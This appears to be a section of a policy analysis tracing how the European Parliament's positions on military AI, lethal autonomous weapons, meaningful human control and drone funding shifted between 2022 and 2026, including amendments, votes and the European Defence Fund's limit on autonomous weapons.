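Parliament has commented more clearly on the hub's work than on the hub itself. Its resolution of February 2024 calls for a stronger EDA and more investment in innovation, but does not name HEDI. Its most direct comment is in paragraph 122 of *Drones and new systems of warfare* (2026), a resolution of 22 January. Parliament welcomes the first OPEX campaign and asks the EDA to turn it into a permanent accelerator for drones and counter-drone systems, with short competitive calls and feedback from the front line. It credits the campaign to the agency without naming the hub.

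Members did not make that request conditional on human control. They called for meaningful human control over lethal force in paragraph 180, but addressed that call to the member states. The defence committee had come closer to linking the two aims in its report on the resolution. Unmanned Airspace quotes a passage in which the committee encourages a drone innovation mechanism under the EDA, with ethical and legal standards that develop "in parallel with technological innovation".

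In its reply to the resolution, the Commission mentioned HEDI in response to paragraphs 73 and 74, on support for small firms, and described it as "interlinked" with EUDIS. It went from paragraph 118 to paragraph 137 without discussing the proposed accelerator. This is understandable because members had addressed that request to the EDA, which the Commission does not run.

Parliament's scrutiny is therefore mostly indirect. SEDE can question Kallas and invite the agency's chief executive to its meetings. Parliament has more influence over the projects that the EDA manages for the European Defence Fund, because Parliament helps write the fund's rules. Member states fund the hub itself through the agency.

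In its annual CSDP report for 2022, the European Parliament asked for adequate scrutiny of EU defence initiatives, including a full defence committee and a role for SEDE as co-deciding committee on defence legislation. It got the committee, but HEDI is based on a decision by defence ministers, not a law that Parliament could amend. The agency reports on the hub's progress to the same ministers in the Steering Board, who decide what the hub does next.

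## How Parliament's position developed after the Compass, June 2022 to 2026

Parliament called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons in February 2022. In its annual CSDP resolutions of January 2023 and February 2024, it called for more money for defence technology and less dependence on foreign suppliers, but did not repeat the call for a ban or mention human control over weapons. It returned to human control in January 2026, in a resolution on drones.

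| Point | February 2022 | January 2023 | February 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on autonomous weapons | Requested | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Meaningful human control | Requested | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| 2018 resolution on autonomous weapons | Cited | Cited | Not cited |
| AI | An opportunity and a challenge | A capability to develop | Mainly a threat |
| Technological sovereignty | Requested | Not named, but members wanted less dependence | Requested |

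### The recommendation of June 2022

On 8 June 2022 Parliament adopted a non-binding recommendation to the Council and the High Representative on EU foreign and defence policy after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Parltrack's *Activities of Alviina ALAMETSÄ related to 2022/2050(INI)* shows that Alametsä, a Finnish Green, used two of the recommendation's points a few months later when she proposed changes to the next annual report.

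The first point concerns the Compass's plan for a rapidly deployable EU force, which members called "not ambitious enough". They wanted a permanent multinational unit instead, with a land brigade of around 5,000 troops and air, naval and special forces. Its leading elements would be ready to move within two to three days. Alametsä cited the second point in support of a new fund outside the EU budget. Governments would pay part of their defence budgets into the fund, which would cover equipment from joint research to maintenance.

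On both points, then, members wanted more military capability than the Compass provided.

### AI and autonomous weapons in the January 2023 resolution

Parliament adopted its first annual CSDP resolution since the Compass on 18 January 2023, by 459 votes to 93, with 85 abstentions. The rapporteur was Tom Vandenkendelaere, a Belgian from the European People's Party. Parliament's official summary does not mention AI, but several passages in the full text do (in Polish, European Parliament, *Realizacja wspólnej polityki bezpieczeństwa i obrony*, 2023).

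In recital R, members write that data and technologies such as AI are increasingly important for staying militarily competitive. Their examples include cyber weapons guided by AI, drones, and autonomous or semi-autonomous weapons and vehicles. Parliament therefore named autonomous weapons, which the governments never did in the Compass. It listed them among the new or improved capabilities that armed forces were developing, but attached no condition to them.

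The requests that follow are mostly about keeping up technologically. In paragraph 34, members ask for further development of AI and quantum computing, with strong links between military and civilian innovation. In paragraph 70, they want the EU and NATO to keep their global technological lead in military capabilities.

In this resolution, members ask for much of what "technological sovereignty" covers, though they do not use the term. In paragraph 18, they link resilience to reducing dependence in rare earths, computer chips, drones and autonomous military equipment. In paragraph 30, they want the EU to keep state-owned companies from non-partner countries out of its defence supply chains.

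Members also urge some restraint. They cite the 2018 resolution in the preamble, and in paragraph 18 they say they are deeply concerned about the malicious use of drones. They also want the EU to try to prevent an arms race in hypersonic missiles, which Russia has used in Ukraine, but they make no similar request for autonomous weapons.

### How the call for a ban dropped out

At least one member had tried to keep the ban. In amendment 181, proposed at the committee stage, Alametsä called for much more investment in arms control and disarmament. She also asked the EU and its member states to work towards an international agreement to ban lethal autonomous weapons and "to regulate weapons containing AI components".

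Alametsä's wording would make lethal autonomous weapons illegal and allow other weapons that use AI, subject to rules. It was clearer than Parliament's 2021 resolution on AI, which left the scope of a ban uncertain.

Paragraph 25 of the adopted resolution opens with almost the same request for investment in arms control, but then moves straight on to arms exports. The ban and the rules for other AI weapons are both missing. Several of her other proposals fared better:

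| Alametsä's proposal | Adopted resolution |
|---|---|
| Cite the 2018 resolution (amendment 17) | Included in the preamble |
| Invest more in arms control (181) | Included in paragraph 25 |
| Ban lethal autonomous weapons (181) | Missing |
| Regulate weapons with AI components (181) | Missing |
| Create an effective EU policy on arms exports (183) | Included in paragraph 26, almost unchanged |
| Create a defence fund outside the EU budget (233) | Included in paragraph 33 |

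The table shows what the final text included, but it does not prove that each passage came from her, because other members may have proposed some of the same things.

Parltrack's *41 Amendments of Bart GROOTHUIS related to 2022/2050(INI)* includes a proposal by Groothuis, a Dutch liberal, for more EU support for high-tech defence systems that single member states could not afford. Paragraph 34 uses very similar wording and includes his aim of relying less on foreign suppliers. It omits only his examples, such as defences against hypersonic missiles.

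The difficulty with proposals for limits was probably specific to autonomous weapons, because the export paragraphs are strict. In paragraph 25, members even ask governments to stop issuing export licences when there is a clear risk that the buyer will use the equipment for aggression against another country.

It is unclear who removed the clause or why. Committees often merge amendments into compromise texts, so a clause can disappear without a separate vote. Some members may have thought citing the 2018 resolution was enough. Others may have been reluctant to call for a ban while Ukraine was using drones to defend itself.

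Alametsä had been the shadow rapporteur for the Greens, which means that she followed the report for her group, and she voted for the final text without the ban. So did most of her colleagues, according to the European Parliament's roll-call data as compiled by the website HowTheyVote.eu:

| Group | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| European People's Party | 164 | 0 | 2 |
| Socialists and Democrats | 112 | 2 | 6 |
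| Renew | 93 | 0 | 4 |
| Greens/European Free Alliance | 56 | 0 | 9 |
| Identity and Democracy | 23 | 30 | 6 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists | 4 | 9 | 44 |
| The Left | 0 | 26 | 7 |
| Members outside any group | 7 | 26 | 7 |

In December 2021, all six Green committee members voted against a report even though it called for a ban. Thirteen months later, no Green voted against a resolution that lacked one. The war in Ukraine is the most likely explanation, since much of the 2023 resolution concerns military aid and the vote covered the whole text.

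### February 2024: sovereignty as a goal, AI as a threat

Parliament adopted its next major text on the Compass, which dealt with space, on 23 November 2023 by 500 votes to 43, with 18 abstentions. This was a larger share of the vote than any of the annual resolutions received. Three months later, in paragraph 77 of the annual CSDP resolution, Members called "autonomous access to space" critical to European defence, using "autonomous" to describe Europe rather than machines, as the Compass does.

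The European Parliament adopted that annual resolution on 28 February 2024. It follows the Compass more closely than earlier resolutions did, with separate headings for Act, Invest, Secure and Partner. In paragraph 18, members want the governments to update the Compass with lessons from Ukraine and the Middle East, and then review it regularly. They also ask the EEAS to report to SEDE on how the governments are carrying it out.

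In Recital Q, Members write that, "as outlined in the Strategic Compass", the EU must go further towards "open strategic autonomy and technological sovereignty". This is a generous reading of the Compass, because the governments limited that goal to "some" critical areas.

Paragraph 44 is more careful. There, members want greater "technological autonomy" so that the EU can develop, produce and deploy its own technologies "in critical areas". They also want companies in Europe to assemble defence products where possible. The practical requests elsewhere are aimed largely at China:

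- tighter screening of foreign investment in critical infrastructure, such as ports and undersea cables
- new laws to protect digital supply chains from risky suppliers
- EU rules on exporting technologies and intellectual property that are critical to defence
- measures to restrict or exclude high-risk suppliers, especially those linked to the Chinese government

Members did not want Europe to cut itself off from its allies. In paragraph 29, they ask the EU not to obstruct purchases of equipment from like-minded countries, and they call the United States the EU's most important ally.

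AI comes up only three times. In recital AC, members predict that AI, quantum computing, hypersonic missiles and "increasingly 'intelligent' drone swarm technologies" will enable future hybrid attacks. In paragraph 51, they worry about disinformation made with AI, particularly before elections. AI is presented as useful to the EU itself only in paragraph 57, for secure communications on its missions abroad. Members also want those missions to train partners in coping with EDTs, which they say are rapidly reaching "frozen conflicts".

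This differs from the 2023 resolution, in which members asked for further development of AI. In 2024 they asked for more investment in defence innovation without naming the technologies. The emphasis on threats may help explain why there is so little on responsible use. If AI is mainly something Russia or China might use against Europe, the obvious response is better defences rather than rules on human control, which would also bind Europe's own armed forces.

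Paragraph 95, on arms control, repeats the 2023 call for much more investment in arms control and disarmament. It does not mention autonomous weapons and no longer includes the earlier request on hypersonic missiles. Members refer to humanitarian law several times elsewhere, but in connection with Gaza and weapons for Ukraine, not new technology.

Members also stopped citing the 2018 resolution, but this is weak evidence that they had changed their minds about autonomous weapons, because they had shortened the whole list of citations. In 2023 they cited many of Parliament's older resolutions, on subjects from military mobility to cyber defence. In 2024 they cited none of its texts from before 2022, apart from a 1999 recommendation on a civil peace corps. The missing demand is better evidence of a change, because they rewrote the arms-control paragraph and had room to include it.

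### Human control returns in 2026

The April 2025 resolution, the first annual CSDP resolution after the 2024 elections, passed by 399 votes to 198, with 71 abstentions. According to the European Parliament's summary, members considered threats to European security greater than at any time since the Second World War.

Some members wanted to keep the earlier language on sovereignty. Parltrack's *46 Amendments of Raphaël GLUCKSMANN related to 2024/2082(INI)* shows that Glucksmann, who sits with the Socialists, proposed recital Q from 2024 again word for word, including its generous reading of the Compass.

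The next annual resolution, from the Dutch Socialist Thijs Reuten, passed on 21 January 2026 by 395 votes to 197, with 70 abstentions. Agence Europe's *European Parliament denounces unpredictability of US foreign policy* (2026) reports that members saw the new American security strategy as another reason for Europe to take responsibility for its own security. Two years earlier, their worries about dependence had centred on China. They now warned of the "growing unpredictability" of the United States, though they still recognised NATO's role in collective defence.

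Parliament adopted its resolution on drones the next day, by 483 votes to 68, with 76 abstentions. About 77 percent of those voting supported it, compared with 60 percent for the annual resolution. The difference is poor evidence of members' views on technology alone, because the annual resolutions also cover unrelated foreign policy disputes.

In the drones resolution, members argued that the spread of precision weapons had permanently changed the battlefield, according to the European Parliament's English summary. Dependence on foreign suppliers was again a major concern. Marinescu (2026), in *EU under drone pressure*, cites the defence committee's figure that 60 percent of the components in drones used in the EU come from the United States and China. On that figure, buying less from China would remove only part of the dependence. The European Parliament's French summary lists sensors,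 batteries and semiconductors among the parts dominated by certain non-EU suppliers.

The same resolution also sets clearer limits than the annual resolutions of 2023 and 2024. Members want all military use of drones to comply fully with international law, including human rights law.

Paragraph 180 calls for meaningful human control over lethal force, restoring one of the two main demands from 2018 and February 2022. The other demand was an international ban. The two are separate because a government can promise to keep humans in control of its own weapons and still oppose a treaty that would make the promise binding.

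Members also addressed paragraph 180 to individual member states, whereas in 2018 they had asked for a common EU position, which requires unanimity. This could be a weaker request, since 27 separate promises may differ, but national governments command the armed forces that would use these weapons, and each can act without waiting for the others.

### What new laws could change

The European Defence Fund's limit on autonomous weapons stays in force until Parliament and the Council change it. Dropping a demand from a resolution doesn't change anyone's legal duties, so new legislation matters more for that limit than any of the resolutions above.

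The defence simplification package, known as Omnibus V, affects the fund most directly. The Commission proposed it in June 2025 to speed up permits for defence projects, simplify procurement and make it easier to move defence equipment between member states. It would also amend the fund's regulation to reduce the burden on applicants. Simpler paperwork would not by itself affect the limit in Article 10(6), which would remain unless Parliament and the Council rewrote or deleted that article.

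The ethics procedure in Article 7 could be more tempting to simplify, because it adds work to every application. Shortening it would leave the limit in place but might make the limit harder to enforce, since the Commission needs detailed information to judge how much control an operator really has.

In June 2026, parliamentary committees backed AGILE, the pilot programme for faster delivery of defence technology, but the institutions still had to agree on the final text.

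If AGILE pays for projects under its own regulation, the fund's limit will not apply unless that regulation includes it or refers to the fund's rules. The wording could matter more for AGILE than it did for the fund, because a programme built for speed is likely to support products already close to use.

### Has capability displaced restraint?

One of two plausible readings of this record is that Parliament's interest in military capability has pushed out its interest in restraint. The Left comes closest to this view. Demirel and two colleagues set out the group's objections in their 2021 minority report, and none of the group's members voted for the January 2023 resolution. But the 2021 objections covered much more than autonomous weapons, and they dated from a time when Parliament was still calling for a ban.

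Parliament asked for a ban and human control in its annual resolution of February 2022, but for neither in the next two. Alametsä had put this wording before the committee, so its omission in 2023 was not simply an oversight. Over the same period, members kept asking for more defence spending, including another €1 billion for the European Defence Fund in 2024 on top of an agreed increase of €1.5 billion.

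On the other reading, Parliament did not need to keep restating its limits, because existing law and its earlier resolutions already set them. Turek's account of how Parliament got its limit into the fund's regulation is the best evidence for this. Members cited that regulation again in 2023 and 2024. The extra money they wanted for the fund would also be subject to the limit, so it would increase both capability and restraint.

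Members also sought more oversight of this money. In paragraph 108 of the 2024 resolution, they repeated their demand that the Commission adopt the work programmes of EU defence industry schemes through delegated acts, which Parliament can object to before they take effect. Members could then question what the fund pays for each year.

But the timing weakens this second reading. The fund's limit became law in April 2021, and Parliament still called for a ban and for human control ten months later, so members evidently did not think the limit made those demands unnecessary. By January 2023, nothing in the fund's rules had changed to make the limit more adequate.

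If Turek is right that lawmakers did not consider general international law sufficient, the references to humanitarian law in later resolutions cannot fully replace the missing demands. The European Student Think Tank also found shortcomings in the EU's approach after analysing twenty documents, and in May 2025 it recommended changes to the existing norms and laws.

The claim of displacement therefore fits the annual resolutions of 2023 and 2024 better, but it is too strong for the whole period. The funding limit survived, and by January 2026 Parliament had raised human control again, in a resolution that also called for faster drone development. The law has never covered weapons that a member state develops with its own money. Parliament can only make requests about those weapons, so it matters more when it stops making them.
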